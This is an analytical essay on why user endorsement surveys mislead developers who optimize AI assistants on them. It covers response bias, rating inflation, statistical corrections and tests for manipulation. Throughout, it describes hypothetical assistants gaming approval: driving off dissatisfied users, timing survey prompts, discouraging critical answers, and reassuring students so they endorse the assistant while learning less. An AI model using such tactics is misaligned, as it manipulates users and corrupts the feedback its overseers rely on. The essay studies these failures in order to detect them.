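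Companies can also survey people inside the product. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, collected 4,076 answers through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. They warn of selection bias because users chose whether to respond. The pop-up also couldn't reach anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT. It missed some current users too, because it appeared on the website, while the voice feature the researchers were interested in was at first available only on mobile devices.

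### Why optimization makes the error worse

A gap in response rates, like a bias in memory, does little harm to a comparison between versions if it is the same for all of them. But once the developer selects versions by their scores, those that widen the gap have an advantage.

A developer can widen the gap by driving off critics early. The new version might open with a hard placement test that discourages the weakest students, who were the least likely to benefit. A developer who tries to keep them then gets a lower score. Suppose a third version persuades the 100 quitters to stay and helps 40 of them. Now 740 students benefit and 260 don't. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second answer the survey, as before, 222 answers are glad and 39 are regretful. The score falls from 87.5% to 85%, although 40 more students have benefited.

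Something similar happens in markets where sellers depend on their ratings. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) finds that as sellers make more sales, their ratings dip at first and then rise, and it attributes the rise to survivorship bias. The average rating can rise because weaker sellers leave, even if no seller improves.

An app can also raise its approval rate by choosing when to ask. Perhaps 70% of students would say they are glad if asked at a random moment, but 80% would say so just after solving a problem. An app that waits until then gains 10 percentage points, as many as it would by helping another 100 of the 1,000 students.

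A version can also discourage unhappy users from answering. If choosing "regret" opens five more questions and choosing "glad" closes the form, some regretful students will give up before they submit it. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), an analysis of a Chinese online marketplace, mentions sellers who suppress complaints more blatantly, by deleting negative reviews or threatening the buyers who wrote them.

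The developer may not notice any of this, particularly if the mix of respondents was already shifting for other reasons, as it may have been among Claude users who submit ratings. If the answers also train a reward model, the damage carries over to the next version. Students using the old version provided 90 examples of a month they regretted, while those using the new one provide only 30. The 100 students who quit provide none, so training can't penalize whatever drove them away.

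### When critics answer but hold back

Getting nearly everyone to answer wouldn't solve the problem if unhappy users hide their opinion when they answer. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) found this on a large website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and design. Employers rate the freelancer in hindsight, when the contract ends, and 82% of those eligible have left a rating. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

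Public ratings might have risen because employers became more satisfied or because they lowered their standards. To help separate the two, the researchers used a second rating that employers felt less pressure to inflate, which the website had begun collecting with a promise not to show it to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of these private ratings were clearly bad, while fewer than 4% of the public ratings were three stars or lower. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Over several months, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose.

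The private ratings covered only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments. They trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. If employers had kept their standards, the later predictions should have matched the actual ratings on average. Actual ratings had risen much more than the predictions, and the researchers attributed over half of the six-year increase to inflation. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the increase to lower standards, and the version published in 2022 says only "much of" it.

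The proposed explanation is that employers dislike giving bad ratings because they hurt the freelancer. Some employers feared retaliation and others didn't want to do harm, and in one survey 20% said they had felt pressure to be more positive. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give them.

A later change to the website in effect tested this explanation. After ten months, the website began to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers became less candid once their ratings had consequences, even though they were nearly anonymous.

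Students have less reason to protect an app than employers have to protect a freelancer. Filippas and colleagues suggest that rating inflation is weaker in less personal settings, such as reviews of products on Amazon. If a student has chatted with an assistant every day for a month, inflation in her ratings may fall somewhere between the two, especially if she thinks a bad score will get the assistant replaced, but nobody seems to have tested this.

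### Correcting for the missing

The developer can remove some of the survivorship bias by listing all 1,000 students before they get the new version and sending each of them the survey, whether or not they still have the app. The assistant can't influence who is on that list, so this remedy still works when the assistant is optimized. It requires only that the developer can still contact the people who leave. Zhang and colleagues could, because they had recruited people through Prolific rather than Character.AI. Of the 439 people who returned to the study, 108 had stopped using the service, and a survey inside the app would have missed them all.

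But people on a fixed list may still not answer. If the 100 students who quit the study assistant answered an email at the same 15% rate as the other dissatisfied students, the score would still be 82%.

*Following up with nonrespondents* goes further. The developer picks 100 of the 760 nonrespondents at random and has someone phone them repeatedly. If all 100 answer, about 64 will say they are glad, and combining their answers with the original ones gives an estimate close to the true 70%. If only half answer, the worst-case range shrinks from 76 points to about 38, ignoring chance error in choosing the 100. To narrow it further, the developer must assume that the people who answered the calls resemble those who never did.

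The assumption that late responders resemble people who never respond is risky if the product affects who responds late. *Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Intervention* reports a trial in which university students who needed more reminders to respond tended to eat more fruit and vegetables and drink less alcohol. The pattern was weaker among students who had access to one part of the programme. The evidence was uncertain, but it suggests that late responders to one version of a product may be a poor guide to users of another version who never respond.

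The developer can also *randomize incentives to respond*, offering some students a small reward for answering and others a large one. Suppose the large reward raises the response rate from 30% to 60% among students who benefited from the new version, and from 10% to 40% among those who didn't. The score falls from 87.5% to 78% because the students who needed more persuading were less satisfied. This method works if the reward changes whether students answer but not what they say. To estimate the views of students who refuse even the large reward, the developer must also assume that they continue the same trend. If the product affects who responds, the method can still work as long as the developer randomizes rewards separately within each version, but it fails if the assistant can tell students how to answer.

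The assignment has to be random. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, planned to randomize reminders in a chatbot trial, but a coding error prevented it, so the first batch of participants got no reminders and the second got daily emails. Participants who got reminders completed more sessions, but the two batches may also have differed in other ways.

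Without a randomized incentive, researchers sometimes use a *Heckman correction*. They model who responds, then adjust the results for an estimated link between responding and the unmeasured causes of the outcome. The correction is most credible when something affects whether people respond but is not otherwise connected to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used several predictors of who would return, including how many Prolific tasks a person had satisfactorily completed. They acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from factors they didn't observe. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used the same method because only 237 of its 1,131 Character.AI users shared their chat histories.

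*Weighting* is the easiest remedy, but the least likely to keep working once the assistant is optimized. It assumes that among students with the same recorded characteristics, glad and dissatisfied ones are equally likely to answer. That assumption is false if a version of the assistant wins by discouraging dissatisfied students from answering. Adding more characteristics helps only if they reveal who is dissatisfied, and the assistant may have changed any that were recorded after students started using it.

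*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, are a compromise between weighting and worst-case limits. They apply to people who would answer whichever version they got, and assume that switching versions doesn't make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. The old version of the study assistant got 300 answers and the new one 240, so the developer removes 60 answers from the old version's results. Removing the 60 least favourable gives the old version a score of 87.5%, and removing the 60 most favourable instead gives 62.5%. The new version's advantage is therefore between 0 and 25 points, a range that correctly includes no improvement. In two of the four persuasion experiments, dropout differed between groups, and the researchers used Lee bounds to check that the AI's advantage over human persuaders remained.

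An optimized product can violate the assumption by discouraging critics and encouraging fans at the same time. Suppose the new version also gets 60 more glad students to answer, perhaps by reminding those who have just praised it. The new version then has 270 glad answers and 30 regretful ones. Both versions have 300 answers, so the method removes none and shows an improvement of exactly 20 points, when there was no improvement. So equal response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people responded.

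Worst-case limits need no assumption about why answers are missing, so they stay valid however strongly the product influences who responds. The lower limit could also replace the usual score. If the developer counts every student who hasn't said she is glad as a failure to endorse, both versions in the opening example score 21%, and driving critics away doesn't raise the score. Cursor used similar reasoning when it counted its coding agent's broken calls as failures. But raising the response rate among glad students from 30% to 40% would still raise the score to 28% without helping anyone, so the developer would have to keep the assistant and its product team from deciding who gets a reminder.

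## Studies that compare what people endorsed with what happened to them

Even if all 1,000 students answered the survey honestly, some would be wrong about whether the assistant had helped them. To find out how wrong such judgments are, researchers need people's opinions, a measured outcome and a comparison group. The studies of counselling, lectures and programming below have all three. Nobody used the opinions in these studies to choose or train anything, so a developer should expect errors of this kind before optimization begins.

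### Fond memories of a programme that may have done harm

In the 1930s, the physician Richard Clarke Cabot set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, which tried to keep boys out of crime by giving them a steady adult friend. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched boys in pairs on traits such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families, visiting about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. The other boys got no special services. After wartime cuts, 253 pairs remained.

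*A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) traced the men through official records and questionnaires thirty years after the programme ended. About two-thirds of the treated men who gave an opinion said the programme had helped them, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. But the treated men were significantly more likely than the untreated men to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before the age of 35. They also had less prestigious jobs.

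The men gave these endorsements very late, when they knew how their lives had turned out, but they couldn't know how they would have fared without a counsellor.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. If two-thirds of the men had each gained one unit of benefit and the rest had each lost three, the average man would have lost a third of a unit, but two-thirds could still truthfully say that the programme had helped them. The share of men who said it helped doesn't measure how much each one gained or lost. The men may also have valued things that court and hospital records don't measure, such as an adult's interest in them.

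Only 54% of the treated men answered McCord's questionnaire, so the two-thirds may not represent the whole group. The evidence of harm has weaknesses too. NZ Skeptics, a New Zealand society that examines doubtful claims, argues that each difference was very small and that, with so many outcomes compared, a few could have reached significance by chance. Welsh and colleagues checked deaths 72 years after the programme and found no significant difference. In the 235 pairs they could fully trace, 220 treated men and 210 untreated men had died. The study is better evidence that the benefits people reported did not appear in the records than that the programme harmed them.

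### Lectures that felt better and taught less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes where students worked actively on problems. Both classes used the same content and handouts, and the instructors didn't try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

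Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news site, students who had heard the lecture agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed it, had learned a great deal and wished all their physics courses were taught that way. Deslauriers and McCarty repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result. Almost 150 students took part.

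Students who struggle with a problem can feel that they aren't learning, and they can easily mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. The study assistant's developer faces the same choice between a version that explains every solution clearly and one that makes students attempt the problem first. If students rate each session as it ends, they could rate the explaining version higher even though it teaches them less.

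Students gave these ratings right after class, and some of the gap might close with time. Boise State University's summary notes that the students had little experience with participatory classes, so the method may have felt unusually hard. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, students can discover the value of active work for themselves over a semester. This supports surveying them on day 30 instead of after each session, although the experiment compared single classes and didn't test a later survey.

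### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that compared programmers' opinions of AI tools with the tools' actual effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. After the study, the programmers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

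| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On these averages, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it took 48. Experience did little to correct this belief. A programmer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without AI.

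A programmer could still have been right to be glad they used AI, even if it didn't save them time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

The main objection is that the setting was unusual. The programmers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left AI less room to help, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slows people down elsewhere. The study also had only 16 programmers, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 39% slowdown.

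The tools have changed a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with the tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how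 much. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as the effect of current ones.

Estimates of the gap between what people believe and what is measured are harder to update. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it knew of no other study that had both asked people about an effect and measured that effect in the same people. Its new survey of 349 technical workers did not measure outcomes. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected the two figures to differ, because people use AI for extra tasks that become quick to do but matter little, such as building an elaborate dashboard.

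METR's researchers also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, they may have corrected too far, or they may have done different work.

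A programmer's opinion can also overlook problems that affect colleagues or appear later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains. These figures come from a vendor and don't isolate the effect of AI, but they suggest that a developer could be pleased with a month of fast work before its bugs appear the following month.

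### Doing worse once the help is gone

A similar delay can occur when a student does her homework with an assistant and then takes the exam without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the problem. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

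| Experiment | Solved without help, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

Part of the large gap in the first experiment came from how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with weak skills could solve enough problems by copying the chatbot's answers. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment measured skill with a pretest taken without AI. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap in problems solved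 shrank from 17 points to 6.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints might have done better anyway.

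Liu and colleagues do not report whether participants thought they had learned less, or whether they were glad of the help. An endorsement survey could miss the harm found in their experiments, but the experiments don't show that users were unaware of it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade within hours or build up over months of use.

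An earlier experiment, which Liu and colleagues cite, did measure students' beliefs. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey maths practice with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or with no AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better, but scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. Both groups judged their chatbot's effect too favourably, even though no developer had trained either chatbot to win their approval.

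### What people can report accurately

The same studies show that people can report simpler facts accurately. In METR's first trial, the completion times came from the programmers' own reports on each task. Looking back over the study, the programmers noticed no slowdown, but the researchers found one when they compared the reported times for tasks with and without AI. Although the programmers misjudged the difference AI made, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

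Participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment also generally knew whether they had used the chatbot. Of the 37 who said they hadn't, 31 had sent it no messages.

People seem to be most reliable about events they witnessed and least reliable about how things would otherwise have gone. A student can probably report whether she tried her last problem before asking an app for the solution, or whether the app crashed during revision. But when she says she is glad she relied on it, she is also guessing how the month would have gone without it. Her guess should be better if she has something to compare with, such as an earlier course she took without the app.

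These people had little reason to distort their answers, and nobody was competing for their approval. Universities and hospitals collect opinions under different conditions.

### When satisfaction carries a reward

Many universities consider student evaluations when they decide which lecturers to promote. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), economists Scott Carrell and James West compared such evaluations with the later grades of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses, and everyone in a course takes the same exams. It also requires follow-on courses, so weak students can't avoid the next stage of mathematics.

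Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get better evaluations, but those who most improved their students' grades in later, more advanced courses tended to get worse ones. Less experienced professors were generally better at raising introductory grades, and more experienced professors were better at raising later ones. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught closely to the exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped them in later courses.

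The evaluations followed achievement in the course students had just taken, but they failed as a guide to what students would need next. A study assistant could produce the same pattern if the day-30 survey came after the first statistics exam and before the course that builds on it.

The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in professor quality raised grades in the introductory course by about 0.05 standard deviations. Military cadets in mathematics courses may also not be typical. The study shows which professors the reward would favour, but it can't show that the reward caused anyone to teach worse, because the researchers didn't compare professors before and after evaluations affected their careers.

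Medicine offers a more disputed example. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analyzed a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their doctors' communication and their health care over the previous year. After adjusting for health, income and other differences, the study found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of being admitted to hospital than the least satisfied, spent about 9% more on care and prescription drugs, and had a 26% higher risk of dying during the follow-up, which averaged about four years.

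One interpretation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments. But satisfaction wasn't randomly assigned, and people who are seriously ill in ways the survey didn't record may see their doctors more often, feel closer to them and also die sooner. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed data from the same survey and found a significant link only for deaths that medical care couldn't have prevented, which harmful treatment doesn't easily explain. A year later, more than half the patients had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale, so a single rating is weak evidence about years of care.

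By contrast, a review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Patients can observe whether a doctor listened or a nurse explained the medicines, both of which can affect recovery directly. This is some of the best evidence that later reports can track outcomes, though most of it is also observational.

Fenton and colleagues' data predate October 2012, when Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to tie part of its hospital payments to patient surveys. Some doctors then complained that questions about pain control rewarded hospitals for prescribing opioids. Medicare removed those questions from the payment formula a few years later, although it said it knew of no studies showing this effect. The surveys measured how patients felt about their pain treatment but not whether it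 was good for them, so Medicare had to decide without knowing whether the reward was distorting care.

### Why an official goal may spoil the measure

Economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have studied happiness surveys for years and think the answers are informative. But in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), they argue that governments shouldn't make average reported happiness an official goal. People have little reason to answer a survey dishonestly when nothing depends on it. If policy followed the results, respondents would have a reason to misreport how they feel in order to influence it, and governments would have a reason to manipulate the figure, as they have sometimes done with other economic statistics. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and the design of institutions, and leave the choice of goals to citizens.

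Frey and Stutzer's argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how large the distortion would be. The freelance marketplace gives the argument some support, since employers' private ratings began to rise when the website started publishing their averages. Strategic answers are probably a smaller danger for the study assistant, because one student among thousands can barely change the score and may not care which version ships. But the incentive to influence those answers is stronger than in Frey and Stutzer's case. A government that wanted a better happiness figure could adjust the survey, but it doesn't talk to each citizen every day, as a study assistant may.

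## Telling real benefit from manipulated endorsement

A higher endorsement score could mean that students are better off, that they have come to value something new, or that they have been led to judge the month more leniently. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs experiments built into the survey, records from before the students started, or evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions.

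Some of the available tests come from medicine, where researchers have long known that patients' standards change as they recover or adapt. Those tests have been evaluated on people who rated their own health weeks to years apart, not on users' immediate or later ratings of an assistant.

### What an unaided test adds

In the A/B test from the discussion of formal models, 62% of students endorsed an assistant that coached them honestly, and 75% endorsed one that spent some of its time reassuring them about their progress. Suppose the developer also has all the students take a statistics test without the app, and 60% of the honestly coached students pass, but only 50% of those who used the reassuring version do. With 400 students per version, chance would rarely produce gaps this large.

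The developer assigned the versions at random, so the reassuring version caused both the higher endorsement and the lower pass rate. In every hundred students, the answers and test results might combine like this:

| Version | Passed, glad | Passed, not glad | Failed, glad | Failed, not glad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Reassuring | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 |

Most of the change is among students who failed. If nobody passes only with the reassuring version, ten of the 50 students who failed with it would have passed with honest coaching, and the other 40 would have failed either way. Even if all ten are glad, so are 20 of the other 40, compared with 8 of the 40 after honest coaching. So at least 12 students in every hundred would fail either way but are glad only if they get the reassuring version.

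The developer can conclude that the rise in endorsement didn't come from students learning more of what the test measures. But those 12 students aren't necessarily mistaken. The reassuring version may have made their month less stressful or saved them time, or they may have decided they only need to read statistics, not produce them.

### Varying only the influence

The two versions differ in both their teaching and their reassurance, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. The developer could build four versions instead, combining each kind of teaching with and without reassurance. On the assumptions of the original example, the endorsement scores would be:

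| Teaching | Without reassurance | With reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% pass | 62% | 78% |
| 50% pass | 55% | 75% |

Reassurance adds 16 or 20 points to the score without changing how many students pass. It also makes the score less sensitive to teaching quality, since better teaching adds 7 points without reassurance and only 3 with it. A result like this suggests manipulation if students' stress, study time and other outcomes also stay the same.

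If those outcomes improve, the reassurance may be helpful. A calmer student may sleep better and keep practising, and a developer who measures only pass rates could miss these benefits and mistake the reassurance for manipulation.

It's also hard to know what to vary. An engineer can remove a weekly message about progress, but reinforcement learning may have spread the influence across thousands of small choices of wording. It may also have taught the model to influence mainly a few students, as it did in the experiments with simulated users, in which case the average would barely change.

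### Who asks, and what users wanted at the start

In a simpler experiment, the assistant surveys a random half of each group and the university surveys the other half, with the same question on the same day. Suppose 75% endorse the reassuring version when the assistant asks and 66% when the university does, compared with 62% and 61% for honest coaching. The reassuring version's lead shrinks from 13 points to 5, so most of it depends on who is asking.

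Politeness to a familiar assistant could cause such a gap, but so could different response rates in the two halves, or students' reluctance to tell their university that they relied on AI. Even without these problems, the comparison can detect only influence at the moment of answering. If the assistant has changed what a student remembers or expects, she will give the same answer no matter who asks.

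To look for that deeper change, the developer can ask students on the first day what they want from the month and what grade they would be content with. On day 30, the developer asks whether they are glad and what grade would content them now, and checks how many met their original goals. It would be a warning sign if more users of the reassuring version were glad but fewer had met their goals, or if the grade they would accept had fallen from 65 to 56 while other students' had barely changed.

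The record also protects against students misremembering how much they knew or wanted. But a first-day goal may be naive, and a student who drops it may have learned something. Asking a student about her goals may also create one she didn't have. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people construct preferences as they answer, influenced by the wording and the alternatives, and conclude that asking about a preference helps form it. The developer could ask only a random half of the students on day 1, to see whether the question changes their later answers.

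### Measuring a shifted scale

Two identical answers can mean different things if the student has changed how she uses the scale. Quality-of-life researchers call this *response shift*. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds. In *recalibration*, a patient's internal standards change, so she now calls the same pain moderate instead of severe. In *reprioritization*, she changes how much she values different parts of her life. In *reconceptualization*, she changes what she means by health or quality of life.

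The usual way to detect recalibration is a *then-test*. At a follow-up, patients rate their current health, then rate their health at the start again, from their present point of view. The shift is the difference between the improvement measured each way:

$$(\text{now} - \text{recalled start}) - (\text{now} - \text{original start}) = \text{original start} - \text{recalled start}.$$

Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used the then-test with 171 people having a knee ligament rebuilt. On a 100-point scale for symptoms such as stiffness and swelling, where higher is better, patients averaged 64 before surgery and 79 a year later, a gain of 15 points. When they rated their pre-surgery condition again a year after surgery, they averaged 49, which makes the gain 30. Over two years and six scales,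 the average difference between the original and later ratings of their pre-surgery condition ranged from 3 to 18 points.

A student could take the same test by rating her skill at statistics on day 1, then rating her day-1 skill again on day 30. If the assistant has lowered her standards, she may rate her old self more highly than she did at the time. If she rates her old self lower, the assistant may have taught her what good work looks like, or it may have kept telling her how lost she used to be. A large drop in the rating without better test results would suggest that the assistant kept telling her she had been lost. The developer can also compare her day-30 rating of her old self with her score on a quiz from day 1, but there is no equivalent check for a patient's sense of her quality of life.

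The then-test works only if people remember their earlier state and judge both states by the same standard. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested this by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered. The patients rated themselves before radiotherapy, and about six weeks later rated both their current state and the earlier one. Only 60 of their 162 later answers about the earlier week covered the same period as the original answers and described it similarly. Patients also changed their standard of comparison more often between the "now" and "then" questions, answered in one sitting, than between the original and later ratings (83 times versus 70).

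Marmura and colleagues accept that no valid method separates changed standards from faulty memory, but they doubt that memory explains most of the shift. In their earlier interviews, patients who saw their original scores explained how their perspective had changed rather than treating those scores as the truth. Sawatzky and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 then-test studies that found generally small effects.

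Marmura and colleagues recommend comparing only the final ratings of randomly assigned groups. This avoids the problem if both treatments shift standards equally, but they may not. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a depression trial in which response shift was larger with psychotherapy than with medication, perhaps because therapy also teaches patients about depression. Similarly, a developer can't assume that two assistants leave students with the same standards.

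With *anchoring vignettes*, respondents rate a fictional person on the same scale they use for themselves, so they don't have to remember how they used to be. A vignette for the study assistant might read: "After a month with an app, Tom can solve regression problems only with the app open. Should he be glad he relied on it?" Suppose 30% of students say yes on day 1, and on day 30 the figure is 35% among those who had honest coaching and 55% among those who had the reassuring version. Tom's description hasn't changed, so the reassuring version has probably made students more lenient.

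Vignettes depend on two assumptions, which *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* takes from earlier work by King and colleagues. People must judge the fictional person by the same standard they use for themselves, and everyone must understand the description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions against objective measures of older adults' mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries, and found that neither held between countries. A flattering assistant could also break the first assumption by persuading a student that her own reliance was sensible without changing her opinion of Tom.

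Ratings of vignettes can also be unstable. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020), 100 patients with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis rated 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. Agreement between the two ratings was poor for nine vignettes and only fair for the other seven, and most changes went in no consistent direction. The researchers concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for studying response shift, at least in such patients.

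That instability makes vignettes useless for diagnosing one student, but much of it would average out in a large experiment. If ratings on a 100-point scale change with a standard deviation of 25, as they did for some of these vignettes, a test with 400 students per version has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points. The developer would still need to find out why the scale had shifted, because a student who now understands regression may judge Tom more harshly.

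### Disclosing the influence

If an assistant has influenced students' answers, the developer can tell them how and ask again. The developer might show a random half of the students with the reassuring version this message: "Your assistant sent weekly messages designed to make you feel better about your progress. Students who didn't get them learned just as much." If their endorsement drops from 75% to 58% while the other half's barely changes without it, many of them were glad only because they didn't know this. The disclosure has to be true, so the developer needs the results of the four-version experiment before writing it.

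Telling students that someone tried to influence them can also lower their ratings unfairly, because they may resent hearing it or guess which answer the researchers expect. To allow for this, the developer could tell another group an equally unflattering but irrelevant fact, such as that the company had missed its own deadlines. The lower ratings would count against the reassurance only if they fell further than that group's.

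Endorsement that survives disclosure may still result from manipulation. Some philosophers hold that manipulation must be hidden from its target, but Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, side with those who think it can work on people who know about it and understand how it works. A student may learn exactly how an assistant changed her values and be grateful for the change. Disclosure is therefore better at exposing false beliefs than changed values.

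### Unaided work and blind judges

Neither a test without the app nor a grade from a lecturer who doesn't know which version a student used depends on her opinion of the assistant. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, show why such evidence is useful. They asked 40 experienced programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and half four. Earlier research suggested that people would rely more on AI when short of time. The researchers counted each programmer's steps, $n$, and had a language model estimate the number an average person would have needed without AI, $m$. The share of work handed to the AI was then

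$$\frac{m-n}{m}.$$

It averaged 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. The programmers rated their own mental effort after the task, and those ratings hardly differed (3.63 and 3.56). They were rating a single task, and a survey weeks later might be more or less accurate.

The programmers also answered ten questions about how their own code worked. Those who had handed more of the work to AI generally understood less, but some who had relied on it heavily still understood their code well, and they had used it to learn about unfamiliar tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues argue that whether someone relies too much on AI depends on what they want from it. A student who wants to pass an unaided exam should therefore be judged by a different test of overreliance than one who only needs a correct table for a report.

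No exam can measure whether relationship advice helped, so blind judges may be the only way to evaluate it. They could read transcripts without knowing which version of the assistant wrote the replies or how the user answered the survey, and decide whether the replies served the goals the user had recorded. But judges may enjoy the same fluent reassurance the user did, and they can't feel whatever relief the advice gave the user.

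If all these tests counted against the reassuring version, the developer would have good reason not to treat its 75% as grounds for release. But the tests wouldn't show which students the assistant had misled, or whether a student who sincerely wants something different on day 30 is better or worse off for the change.

### When a new standard is growth

Ruth, a psychology student, signs up because she wants to run her dissertation statistics herself. A month later she lets the assistant run them, and she fails the unaided test. She spends the time she saves on interviewing patients, which she has come to love. The assistant has often praised her interviews and told her, truthfully, that many researchers leave the statistics to a specialist. She says that she is glad and that her old ambition was never really hers.

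*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Ruth's preferences have clearly changed, but philosophers and economists disagree about what would make the change permissible.

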